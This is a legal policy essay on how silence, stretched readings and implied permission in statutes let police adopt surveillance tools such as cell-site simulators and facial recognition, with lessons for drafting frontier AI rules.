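# Unclear technology laws, state use of AI, and how to draft frontier AI rules that do not authorize it

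## The legal ideas: power, limit and silence

Police forces and security agencies often take up a new surveillance tool before any legislature has decided whether to allow it. They can do this because the law is unclear. Either no statute mentions the tool, or a lawyer can make an old statute on another subject fit. Courts tend to rule years later. The same problem now arises with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Legislators drafting rules for the companies that build these models could add to the problem, because a police force or an intelligence agency could later treat a careless sentence in those rules as permission that nobody meant to give.

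Two American state laws show the difference between granting a power and limiting one. In 2021 Florida expanded the purposes for which police may use drones to include collecting evidence at crime scenes. Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law limits how agencies use the technology. An agency must write an accountability report, test the software, train its staff, and get a warrant or court order before using it for ongoing surveillance or to identify people in real time. *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, a brief by Ezeh, Widgery and Canada for the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes both laws.

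The Florida provision is a legal basis, meaning a rule of law that gives a public body the power to do something. The Washington requirements limit how an agency does it, but they do not settle where the power came from. Some statutes combine the two, so a prosecutor and a defense lawyer will rely on different parts of the same provision. Maryland's, for example, authorizes agencies to use facial recognition to establish probable cause or to identify a person, but only if independent evidence supports the result.

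### Three ways unclear law helps an agency

The simplest case is legislative silence, in which no statute mentions a tool or practice, either to permit or to forbid it. Suppose a sheriff buys software that recognizes people by the way they walk. No state law mentions gait, so the county's lawyer advises that nothing prohibits the software.

An agency may instead cite a statute that gives it only weak support. A stretched reading applies a statute's words to a tool or scale its drafters did not have in mind. Suppose a 1960s law lets officers inspect hotel registers, and a police force cites it to demand a live feed of every booking on a travel website.

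Implied permission is the inference that a law allows a practice by setting conditions on it. Suppose a new act requires police to log each use of emotion-detection software, which no force has yet dared to use. A year later, several forces are using it and cite the logging requirement as proof that the legislature approved.

Implied permission is particularly awkward for drafters because it arises from attempts to protect people. The more detailed a law's safeguards are, the easier it is to argue that legislators considered the practice and accepted it. Stretched readings depend on loose wording, so drafters can limit them with more precise wording. Silence is harder to address in general terms because its effect depends on the default rule for cases the law does not mention. That rule varies between legal systems and, within the United States, between kinds of agency.

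### American agencies and American police

A US federal agency needs a statute that authorizes what it does, so an ordinary agency has no power to act where its statutes are silent. Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey (2026) point out in *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice* that the Federal Communications Commission regulates the communications industry, and nothing in its governing statutes lets it regulate AI in general. Courts check that an agency has stayed within its statute, and they do not let it defend a decision with reasons it thought of afterwards.

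The same principle applies to police in theory but barely constrains them in practice. *Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015) traces this to the breadth of the laws that set up police agencies. The statute behind the Federal Bureau of Investigation lets the Attorney General appoint officers "to detect" crimes against the United States, and adds very little about how. New York City's charter empowers its police to "preserve the public peace, prevent crime, detect and arrest offenders", among similar tasks. Almost any investigative method counts as detecting crime under such broad wording, so police seldom need to ask permission to adopt a new one. The paper also found that Florida's statutes on warrantless searches contained little detail, while the state's administrative code for its Department of Citrus included provisions for telling a Murcott Honey Tangerine from a Tangelo.

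Some statutes cover particular methods, such as the federal wiretapping law. Friedman and Ponomarenko call the result "a bit of a latticework, with many large holes". They attribute this partly to politics, because a legislator who restrains the police risks being blamed if crime rises. They want courts to require new authorization whenever an old, general grant does not plausibly cover what officers are now doing. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman goes further and argues that bulk collection of digital data about people under no suspicion is unconstitutional unless a legislature has authorized and regulated it. He presents the argument as novel, and courts would have to adopt it, so a drafter cannot count on it.

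There is a practical case for general powers. No legislature can list every step in an investigation, and the United States has just under 18,000 separate police forces, most of them with twenty-five officers or fewer. Few of those small forces could write detailed rules from scratch. But general powers also mean that, for state and local police, the law's silence usually counts as permission unless the Constitution forbids the conduct. State legislatures can change that. Bains and colleagues describe justice policy as lying within the states' inherent authority, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws exempts laws on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

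### The president and the zone of twilight

For the federal executive there is a more refined account of silence. In 1952 President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the nation's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, became the most influential of the set. It sorts presidential action by what Congress has done:

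- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges it carries a heavy burden.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in "a zone of twilight", with only his own constitutional powers to rely on.
- If the action goes against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

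Congressional silence falls into Jackson's middle category. He thought that inaction by Congress could "enable, if not invite" the president to act in such cases, and that the outcome would depend more on events than on legal theory. The Federal Communications Commission is in a very different legal position, even though Jackson also insisted that the executive branch has only delegated powers.

Jackson's top category, where the president's power is strongest, includes *implied* authorization. A law that merely sets conditions on a federal practice can therefore move that practice from the zone of twilight into the top category, if a court reads the conditions as implied permission. In that case, a drafter who meant to restrain an agency would have done better to write nothing. Truman lost even though Congress had not explicitly banned the seizure of steel mills. Congress had passed three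 statutory schemes that dealt with taking over private property or with threats to the general economy, and Truman had used none of them. Jackson inferred that Congress had ruled out seizures outside those schemes. Detailed legislation can thus expand or limit the president's power, and if the text does not make clear which it does, a judge will decide.

Jackson called his grouping "somewhat over-simplified". It also concerns the president and those who act under him, and does not directly apply to a city police department.

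### When the Constitution counts something as a search

The main limit on a police force with general powers is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". "Search" has a technical meaning here. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the usual test, under which officers generally conduct a search when they intrude on something a person seeks to keep private, if society is prepared to accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable. To search for evidence of a crime, officers generally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause and only if it specifies the scope of the search. If there is no search, the Amendment does not require a warrant or probable cause, and an officer with a general power to detect crime can go ahead on his own authority.

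For decades, the largest exclusion from what counts as a "search" has been the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in 1976 to a bank customer's checks and deposit slips. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied it to the numbers a man dialed from his home telephone, reasoning that he had given them to the phone company in the ordinary course of business and so "assumed the risk" that the company would pass them to the police. Congress later wrote a statute on pen registers, the devices that record dialed numbers, and police eventually applied it to very different equipment.

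The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to apply the doctrine to seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had used. *Chatrie* extended that ruling to two hours of Google's Location History, which logs a phone's position about every two minutes and can place it within 20 meters. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated location data differently from bank slips because it reveals far more and because people do not share it in any ordinary sense just by using a phone. The government had argued that two hours was too short to matter, but the majority answered that a brief search is still a search.

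In *Chatrie*, the Court did not decide whether the warrant was sufficient, or whether prosecutors could use the evidence even if it was not. It compared location history with emails, photographs and calendars, which suggests that those deserve protection too, but its holding covers only location data. The older decisions on dialed numbers and bank records still stand. Much commercial data falls between these categories, and an agency can plausibly argue that obtaining it is not a search. The test is whether a person's expectation of privacy was reasonable. Drafters also care whether an elected body approved a practice, and the test does not require that.

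### England and the European Convention

English police also rely on broad powers, but theirs come from the common law, which is made by judges case by case. Constables have common law duties to keep the peace and to prevent and detect crime. Courts infer from those duties a power to take reasonable steps to carry them out, such as gathering and keeping information, but not to do anything otherwise unlawful, such as breaking into a house. South Wales Police relied on this power in the Bridges case to defend its use of live facial recognition. On the question of power alone, an English force therefore benefits from statutory silence much as an American one does.

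But the United Kingdom is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 8 protects private life. Any interference by a public authority must be "in accordance with the law". According to the guide to Article 8 from the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, this requires more than some basis in domestic law. People must be able to find the law and foresee, with legal advice if need be, when the authorities may act against them. The law must also define how much discretion officials have and contain adequate safeguards against its arbitrary use.

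A state can fail this test by stretching the wording of a law as well as by relying on its silence. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a facial recognition case, the Russian provisions allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice". The Court strongly doubted that such wide wording, which seemed to cover any type of judicial proceedings, could meet the standard. It called for detailed rules on the scope and application of facial recognition and strong safeguards against abuse, which it said are needed even more when the recognition is live.

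Even an explicit, published power can violate the right to private life. In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights examined regulations that let Bulgaria's national security agency place its officers in private organizations as "agents on cover". These officers hide their employer but may not use surveillance equipment, and Bulgarian law treated them as distinct from "agents under cover", whose use a separate statute restricts. An environmental association could challenge the regulations without showing that anyone had infiltrated it. The Bulgarian courts had found that the regulations had a proper legal basis, but the Strasbourg court unanimously found a violation of Article 8 (Strasbourg Observers, 2026). The head of the agency could deploy an agent on his own decision, for an unlimited time, and no independent body approved or supervised the deployment.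 The court also found that the safeguards a technique needs depend on how far it intrudes, regardless of its technical definition.

European law differs greatly from American law here: where a practice interferes with private life, the government must point to a good enough law, and legal silence counts against it. *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary of the case law by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, is almost a drafter's checklist for secret surveillance: who authorizes it, whom it may cover, for how long, what happens to the data, who supervises, and whether the person ever finds out. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, applies the same test to AI. The test has its own gap, however, because a police force can always argue that what it does is too slight to interfere with private life.

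### Why a general-purpose model is a harder case

A frontier AI model is a very large system, trained on enormous quantities of text and other data, that can do many kinds of work without being built specifically for any of them. The same model can draft letters, translate, write software, interpret photographs and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks by itself. By contrast, a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identity and location, has essentially one use. A legislature that worries about it can name it and regulate it, and an agency that wants one has to buy it, so there is at least a record of the purchase.

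With a general model, police may be able to start a new practice without buying or installing anything. Suppose a department licenses a model to write first drafts of reports from body-camera footage, a use of AI that Ezeh and colleagues say some agencies have already adopted. Later an analyst asks the same model to search three years of license plate records and list the cars regularly parked near a mosque. The second task is a different practice, with different consequences for the people in those records, and the department may find no statute that mentions it. *Lawless Surveillance* (Friedman, 2022) describes how plate readers, phone extractions and street cameras feed stores of data that police may keep indefinitely, almost all of it without regulation, and that AI makes easy to search.

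Legislative silence about a general model leaves many more gaps than silence about a single-purpose device, because people can put the model to uses that legislators cannot list in advance. American lawmaking is poorly suited to this problem. Ezeh and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, no state or locality had a comprehensive set of laws on police use of AI, and the states that had legislated had either limited its adoption or dealt with very specific applications, above all facial recognition. A frontier AI rule, meaning a law or regulation aimed at the developers of the most capable models, covers the whole model rather than a specific application and usually has little to do with the police. Any provision it contains on government users, even a passing exemption, may therefore be the only text on the subject that an agency's lawyer can find.

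## Cell-site simulators and the pen register statute

American police have used cell-site simulators since at least the mid-1990s. For most of that time, the closest statute was a 1986 law about devices attached to telephone lines. Government lawyers first decided that it didn't cover simulators, so agents could use them without asking a court. After Congress changed the wording in 2001, the lawyers decided that it did, and agents could get a court order on very little evidence. Congress did not vote at either point on whether police should have the device.

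### What the device collects

Even when nobody is using it, a mobile phone keeps sending its identifying numbers to the mast with the strongest signal so that calls can reach it. A cell-site simulator imitates a mast, so nearby phones register with it instead. The Harris Corporation makes the best-known model, the StingRay, and people often use that name for any cell-site simulator.

Investigators use simulators in two ways. If they can see a suspect but do not know which phone she carries, they turn on the simulator near her in several places and record the phones that respond. If they know the phone but not where it is, they enter its number and follow the signal. *StingRays* (Lye, 2014), a guide for defense lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, reports accuracy of up to two meters. Police in Tallahassee, Florida, testified that they had gone to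 "every door and every window" of a large apartment complex to find one phone.

Whichever way police use it, the device collects data from every phone in range, which can be several kilometers. Its signals pass through the walls of homes, and it can interrupt bystanders' service. Some models can also capture calls and text messages, though federal policy is to disable that function unless a judge has approved a wiretap.

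The device also bypasses the phone company, which would otherwise keep a copy of the court order and could object if the demand were too broad. Pell and Soghoian (2013), in *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap*, point out that only a simulator's operator knows that the surveillance took place. Stephanie Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Christopher Soghoian was then a technologist at the ACLU.

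### A device attached to a telephone line

*Smith v. Maryland* had left dialed numbers outside the Fourth Amendment, but in 1986 Congress gave them some protection by statute. It required a court order, called a pen/trap order, to use a pen register, which records outgoing numbers, or a trap and trace device, which records incoming ones.

Congress set a very low standard for pen register orders. *In Re Application for Pen Register & Trap/Trace Device* (Smith, 2005) ranked federal surveillance powers by what investigators must show. Stephen Smith was a magistrate judge in Texas, one of the junior federal judges who handle most surveillance applications.

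| What investigators want | What they must show |
|---|---|
| The content of calls (a wiretap) | Probable cause, plus further conditions, such as using a wiretap only as a last resort |
| A person's movements (a tracking device) | Probable cause |
| Records that a phone company holds | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material |
| Numbers dialed and received (pen/trap) | A certificate that the information is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation |

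A judge must sign a pen/trap order if the paperwork is complete, without examining the facts behind the certificate. One federal appeals court has called this role "ministerial in nature". An order lasts sixty days, and the government can renew it. Smith's division of the court alone handled 313 pen register applications in 2004.

The statute begins by prohibiting anyone from using a pen register without a court order, apart from listed exceptions. The definition of "pen register" therefore determines both what the ban covers and what a judge can approve on a certificate alone. A narrow definition leaves new devices unregulated, while a broad one lets judges approve them under the lowest standard in the table.

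The 1986 definition of a pen register covered only devices that recorded numbers "on the telephone line to which such device is attached". In 1995 a drug squad in Orange County, California, planned to use a digital analyzer to learn which mobile phones five named suspects were using. The analyzer, a forerunner of the StingRay, listened to phones without imitating a cell tower. The government argued that it needed no court order but asked for one "out of an abundance of caution".

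Magistrate Judge Edwards (1995), in *Matter of Application of US*, agreed that the government needed no court order to use the analyzer. Investigators would carry it around and switch it on when they saw a suspect making a call, so it would never be attached to a telephone line. Congress had used broader language in the wiretap law, which suggested that it had chosen the word "attached" on purpose. The ban was also part of a criminal statute, and courts read those narrowly. On the Fourth Amendment, Edwards saw no logical difference between the numbers a person dials and the phone's own number.

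Edwards was still uneasy about the device. Congress had made police account for pen registers by requiring orders that named particular telephones, but nobody could name in advance the phones this device would analyze. Agents might pick up bystanders' calls, or analyze any number of phones "without any record being produced". If the statute did apply, Edwards wrote, a proper order would require the agency to keep a log of each phone it analyzed and each number it intercepted. The proposed order did not require one, so Edwards refused to sign it.

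Despite the refusal, the police could still use the device without keeping a log, because Edwards had already ruled that they did not need an order. The ruling matched the Justice Department's advice to its own lawyers. In 1994 one of its offices had advised that agents needed no legal process to track phones, provided they did not capture dialed numbers. A 1997 bulletin for federal prosecutors went further. According to Pell and Soghoian, it advised that "it does not appear that there are constitutional or statutory constraints" on using an analyzer without a warrant, although prosecutors should still seek a pen/trap order when using one as a pen register.

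Edwards read the statute closely, and the reading was probably right. The harm came from the default rule that police could freely use any device the statute did not cover.

### "Signaling information"

In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which redefined a pen register as a device "or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", as long as it does not capture the content of a communication. The Act removed the reference to an attached telephone line and allowed an order to cover a device "attached or applied" to a line "or other facility".

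According to Smith, the bill's supporters presented this as a way to bring email and other internet traffic under the statute. Smith found no summary from the time, including the Justice Department's own, that mentioned tracking mobile phones. But phones and cell towers constantly exchange signaling information. In its *Electronic Surveillance Manual* of June 2005, the Department concluded that the new definition appeared to cover all the non-content information that passes between them. Agents therefore had to get a pen/trap order before using their own device to capture a phone's identifying numbers.

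The department's reading had some support. A House committee report on an earlier bill with identical language listed "a specific cellular telephone identified by its electronic serial number" among the things an order could target. The report also explained that a modern device often cannot be physically attached to anything. Pell and Soghoian accept that the text can bear the department's interpretation, but they object that a legislator reading "signaling information" would have had no notice that it authorized a device that imitates a cell tower and collects data from everyone nearby.

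The new position was stricter than the 1994 advice. Agents who had needed no order now had to apply to a court, certify relevance and accept a time limit. Musgrave's *How the Patriot Act changed FBI's policies for tracking cell phones* describes a 2003 slide deck in which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) explained the change to its agents, and quotes the department's revised manual calling a pen/trap order "the safest method" of collecting these signals directly. The best argument for the department is that Congress had supplied no procedure for simulators, and prosecutors chose the nearest one available rather than none.

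But the nearest procedure used a standard that Congress had set for lists of dialed numbers. Once the amendment brought simulators within the definition, the statute banned their use but also let judges authorize it on a certificate of relevance. A judge who accepted the department's reading could not ask for more. The amendment therefore supplied a legal basis for searching a neighborhood for a phone, without any debate on the point.

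The department did not fully commit to this reading. Lye found that elsewhere in the same manual the department did "not concede" that a simulator was a pen register, and again described the order as a precaution. An FBI training presentation from 2008 called the order a "best practice". On that view, agents did not break the law by skipping the order.

The statute limited what pen registers could collect, but the limit was weak. People type digits after a call connects, such as bank passwords or prescription numbers, and these can be the content of a communication. In 1994 Congress told agencies to use "technology reasonably available" to restrict pen registers to the digits that route a call, which gave agencies no reason to develop such technology themselves. *Only the DOJ Knows*, a 2007 article by Bankston, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, traces what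 followed. In June 2000 the FBI told Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the limit, that its devices continued "to operate as they have for decades". In 2001 Congress expressly barred the collection of content. In 2006 an opinion by Judge Smith revealed that the government was still using pen registers to collect all the digits.

### The word "solely"

Congress had tried to keep police from using pen/trap orders to track people's locations. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) made phone companies design their networks so that police could conduct lawful surveillance. Privacy advocates feared that it would also let police track phone users just by certifying that the information was relevant to an investigation. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, called this a false issue and proposed a clause to settle it. Under the clause, information that police acquire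 "solely pursuant to the authority for pen registers" and trap and trace devices may not include anything that discloses a subscriber's physical location.

By 2005 prosecutors were asking phone companies for live location data anyway, under what became known as a hybrid order. It combined the pen/trap statute with the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law on records that companies hold. Smith set out the reasoning in four steps:

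1. Location data is "signaling" or "routing" information, so the 2001 definition covers it.
2. CALEA forbids getting it "solely" under pen/trap authority, so the government needs some additional authority.
3. The Stored Communications Act supplies one, because location data is a customer record that a judge can order a company to hand over on specific facts.
4. That act has no procedure for continuing surveillance, but the pen/trap statute does, so the two together allow live tracking.

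The department had a respectable argument for this. It denied that it was evading the clause, since an order under the Stored Communications Act requires more evidence than a pen/trap order and a judge reviews the facts independently. It also argued that Congress would not have written "solely" unless it expected the government to get the information through some other process.

Smith rejected the theory in October 2005. Freeh had told Congress that the bill preserved the status quo and had nothing to do with the law on stored records, so the clause could hardly have been meant to invite that law's use. The Stored Communications Act covers existing records and lacks the time limits and renewals that Congress attached to live surveillance. If the 1994 clause already allowed the combination, the 2001 amendment was irrelevant, and if the amendment was necessary, the clause could not have allowed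 it in 1994. None of the three laws mentioned the others, except where CALEA disclaimed pen/trap authority. Smith called the argument a "three-rail bank shot" and held that live location data turns a phone into a tracking device, which requires a warrant.

James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, had refused a similar request that August. The government asked him to reconsider, and he refused again in *In the Matter of an Application of the United States*. A federal court in western New York reached the same conclusion in 2006. Other magistrate judges accepted the theory, but by 2014, according to Lye, a significant majority of courts had rejected it. Smith had hoped the government would appeal so that higher courts could settle the question. There were few appeals, partly because usually only the government could bring one.

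The CALEA clause was an early attempt at a non-authorization clause. As Smith noted, it ruled out one source of authority without specifying which one applied, and the word "solely" let prosecutors combine the forbidden source with another. The clause also applied to phone companies, and the department argued in its 2005 manual that the prohibition did not cover location data that police gathered directly. On that reading, agents using a simulator did not need the hybrid theory, though some department templates used it for simulators anyway.

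### What judges and defendants did not know

These arguments were unlikely to be tested in public. The government applies for a pen/trap order without the other side present, and the court seals the application and the order. A target learns of the surveillance only if prosecutors bring charges and disclose it. In an article that Pell and Soghoian quote, Smith wrote that such orders "all but vanish into a legal void".

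Often the judge did not know about the simulator either. In a 2011 internal email, federal prosecutors in northern California acknowledged that their pen register applications had not made the planned use of simulators "explicit". In a 2007 drug case, neither the trial court nor the federal appeals court in Chicago mentioned a simulator in its opinion. Its apparent use came to light only because the Justice Department included the appeal opinion when it answered Soghoian's request for records on the devices.

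In 2012 drug agents asked Brian Owsley, a magistrate judge in Texas, for an order to help them identify a suspect's new phone. Their application, based on the department's standard model, did not explain the technology or say in how many places and for how long the agents would use it. At a hearing, the lead agent told Owsley that the equipment was a StingRay. Nobody could tell him what would happen to data from bystanders' phones. Owsley refused the order because the statute required it to identify a telephone number or something similar. The agents had no number, which was why they wanted the device.

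Edwards and Owsley, ruling seventeen years apart on different versions of the pen/trap statute, both concluded that it did not apply. Edwards therefore concluded that police needed no order, while Owsley, as Lye reads the opinion, strongly suggested that they needed a warrant. The legislation was silent, so each result depended on the default rule the judge applied. Owsley later said that he might have unknowingly signed applications to use cell-site simulators before, because they looked like ordinary pen register requests.

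The FBI also bound local police to secrecy. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, describes the FBI's agreement with police and prosecutors in Baltimore. They promised not to mention the device in any court proceeding, including a warrant application or a trial, without first notifying the FBI. They also agreed to seek dismissal of a case at the FBI's request if the FBI thought the case might expose the technology. The sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, signed a similar agreement. In the prosecution of Daniel Rigmaiden, whom the government accused of tax fraud, one FBI agent wrote that the team had traced a signal to three apartments and now needed "to develop independent probable cause" for a search warrant, because the FBI did not want to disclose something that is redacted in the released email.

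Rigmaiden represented himself and forced the government to concede that it had used a simulator, that the device had located him inside a particular apartment, and that this amounted to a search. In 2013, the court still denied his motion to exclude the evidence. The government had a warrant that did not describe the device, and the court treated the omission as a "detail of execution".

Secrecy makes it hard to measure how widely police use simulators. Lye counted at least 34 agencies in 15 states that had bought them by 2014, and the Federalist Society article, written a year or two later, reported that more than 60 state and local agencies had used them. Police in Tucson, Arizona, admitted to using one at least five times with no record of any court order. New York City's police used simulators in more than 1,000 cases between 2008 and 2015, for crimes ranging from homicide to identity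 theft, according to *How Lambis and CSLI Litigation Mandate Warrants for Cell-Site Simulator Usage*, a 2017 note in the *Washington University Law Review*.

Pell and Soghoian compare this with the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, which at least some members of Congress knew about and could criticize in guarded terms. Simulators had even less oversight. Pell and Soghoian want Congress to set up a formal channel through which agencies must report new surveillance methods and the legal interpretations behind them.

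### Warrants by policy and by ruling

The federal government adopted warrant policies under pressure from Congress. The FBI issued its policy in 2014, after private meetings between Justice Department officials and the staff of Senators Leahy and Charles Grassley. In September 2015 the Justice Department extended the requirement to all its agencies, with exceptions for emergencies and other exceptional circumstances, and added rules on approval, training and records. The Department of Homeland Security issued a similar policy that year. Neither department's policy binds state or local police acting on their own, and either department can withdraw its policy without Congress's approval. By about 2015, at least twelve states had passed laws requiring a warrant.

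Courts then began to rule on whether the Constitution required a warrant. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), a Maryland appeals court held that Baltimore police needed a warrant to find a suspect inside a house with a simulator, and it upheld the exclusion of the evidence. The police had relied on a pen/trap order under Maryland law. A few months later, in *United States v. Lambis*, a federal court in New York held that agents needed a warrant to use a simulator to find a suspect's apartment. In *Jones v. United States* (2017), the highest local court in Washington, D.C., also held that police needed a warrant. They had used a simulator without one to follow a phone to the car where a man was sitting, and the court reversed his convictions for robbing three women and raping two of them.

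Someone who favors broad police powers can fairly cite *Jones* as an example of the harm in settling such questions late. The Federalist Society article, written before the ruling, defended the police. Its author argued that phone users know their phones constantly connect to the network, so they cannot reasonably expect that information to stay private, and that Congress is better placed than courts to set the limits. The author added that agencies already have procedures for discarding bystanders' data. At the time, most federal appeals courts let police obtain records of a phone's past locations from phone companies without a warrant. *Carpenter* ended that in 2018, which weakened the argument a good deal. But the author also blamed the confusion in the courts partly on the FBI's secrecy, and the ACLU would agree.

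The ruling in *Andrews* came twenty-one years after the Orange County application, and these decisions bind only some courts. They also did not settle the statutory question. Nineteen years after Smith's opinion, courts were still piecing together the rules from laws passed in 1986, 1994 and 2001. In October 2024, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico again considered live location data from phone companies, in *In re Search Warrant Application for Location Information* (2024). The judge accepted the hybrid theory that Smith had rejected, taking "solely" to imply that pen/trap authority could be combined with another law. But the judge also held that a phone becomes a tracking device when police follow it this way, so they must meet the stricter rules for tracking warrants. In the same investigation, agents had applied separately for a warrant to use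 a simulator, which the judge granted on the third attempt.

A 2021 bill would have required a warrant for simulators under federal law, but Congress did not pass it. The pen/trap statute therefore still matters most in emergencies, where the warrant policies make exceptions. The statute lets agents start using a simulator without an order in an emergency, provided they get one within 48 hours. In February 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not always obtained the orders they needed in such cases. ICE has kept using simulators. In September 2025 *Forbes* reported on a warrant that let ICE officers in Utah use one to look for a man who had stayed in the country after being ordered to leave.

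## Facial recognition under general police powers

When British police began scanning faces in public, no statute dealt specifically with facial recognition. They relied on the common law duties of a constable, data protection law and policies they had written themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against one force because of flaws in its policies, but did not rule that the police lacked the power to use the technology. Police rewrote the policies and now scan far more people than they did before the ruling.

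### Live, retrospective and handheld searches

Facial recognition software converts the features of a face into numbers and scores how similar they are to those of another face. Whoever runs the system chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A lower minimum flags more innocent people, and a higher one misses more of the people police want.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025), a consultation paper from Britain's interior ministry, describes the main uses. Live facial recognition compares people passing a camera with a watchlist. The system immediately deletes images of people who don't match, and an officer decides whether to approach anyone who might. Ten forces in England and Wales had used it by December 2025. Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored image, often from a security camera, against photographs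 of people police have previously arrested. Police have had a national tool for this since 2014 and run more than 25,000 searches a month on it. Two forces had also begun using operator-initiated facial recognition, a phone app that lets an officer check the face of someone on the street against the same photographs.

A retrospective search usually starts with a crime and one unidentified person. A live deployment processes the face of everyone who walks past, almost none of whom interest the police. That is why the main British lawsuits have concerned live use, although the law governing retrospective searches is no more specific.

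### Bridges and the power nobody disputed

South Wales Police led the British trials. Between May 2017 and April 2019 it deployed live cameras about 50 times at large public events, and it may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had captured him twice, on a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside a defense exhibition. On the shopping street, the watchlists included 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system flagged ten possible matches in eight hours, two of which were wrong, and police made two arrests.

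Bridges first argued that the police had no legal basis for using the technology. The High Court disagreed in 2019. It held that the police could use the cameras under their common law power to obtain and store information for policing, and the watchlists under the common law and a 1984 statute on police powers.

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process sensitive data such as face measurements only if this is strictly necessary and meets one of several listed conditions. The High Court relied on the condition that the police were exercising a function given to them by an enactment or "rule of law", and it identified that rule as the common law duty to prevent and detect crime. The Act therefore depended on the same general duty that Bridges said was not enough, and was less of an independent safeguard than it appeared.

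By the time *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) reached the Court of Appeal, both sides agreed that the police had the power to use facial recognition cameras. The judges noted this and said they did not have to address the issue. They instead considered whether the force's use of the cameras was "in accordance with the law" under Article 8.

The judges accepted that a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law. They rejected the force's comparison with ordinary photographs and security cameras, because the technology was new and automated and took sensitive data from large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. Judged by that standard, the force's documents left individual officers too much discretion on two questions:

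- **Who could go on a watchlist.** One document allowed "persons where intelligence is required". The judges said this could cover anyone of interest to the police.
- **Where the cameras could go.** The force's lawyer could point only to a sentence reporting that the trials had covered many kinds of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges replied that this described what police had done and laid down no rule about what they could do.

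The court also found that the force's data protection assessment had not properly addressed the risks to people's rights. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, notes that the force had also breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their actions might discriminate.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on each passer-by negligible and held that it did not become weightier because many other people were affected too. They accepted that the balance might differ in a challenge to a general policy rather than to two particular deployments. Still, a drafter worried about mass surveillance cannot expect a court to add up small intrusions on many people.

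The ruling was easy for police to comply with because the judges accepted that a force's own published policies can count as "law" under Article 8. Police could therefore fix both defects themselves, without new legislation from Parliament.

### Growth under rewritten policies

The judges had suggested that the government's code of practice on surveillance cameras could cover watchlists and locations, and it now does. Under the code, chief officers should publish their criteria for both. Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office's immigration arm, quotes the passage in its *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026).

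Essex Police's *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026) acknowledges that no dedicated primary legislation covers live facial recognition. It lists the common law and a code issued under the 1984 statute as the force's power to use the technology, and describes the surrounding rules as a "tapestry". The Home Office calls them a "patchwork" and says that a resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national police guidance document and the local force's policies to understand why there is a camera on the high street.

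The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, recorded 962 arrests as a direct result of live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were for offenses involving violence against women and girls. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the current use, says in its fundraising appeal *Facial recognition fight* that the force scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. That is more than eight times the total for the whole South Wales trial.

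From October 2025 to March 2026 the force tested fixed cameras in Croydon, mounted on structures such as lampposts. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by. The force planned to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In the Home Office press release *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers reported that crime in the area had fallen 10.5% on the previous year. They did not compare Croydon with similar districts, so the figure cannot show how much of the fall was due to the cameras. However, those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, which any argument for restricting the technology must address.

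Police use of handheld facial recognition is also growing. In November 2026, 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out a face-scanning app on London's streets, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that officers could scan people without their consent.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge. Facial recognition cameras had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued.

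The force responded by reviewing its policy. According to Big Brother Watch, the Commissioner accepted that someone could read parts of the old version as allowing a "permissive approach". In September 2024 the force adopted a new version that removed broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list. The lawsuit had improved the rules before any judge heard it, but the judges would now review only the improved rules.

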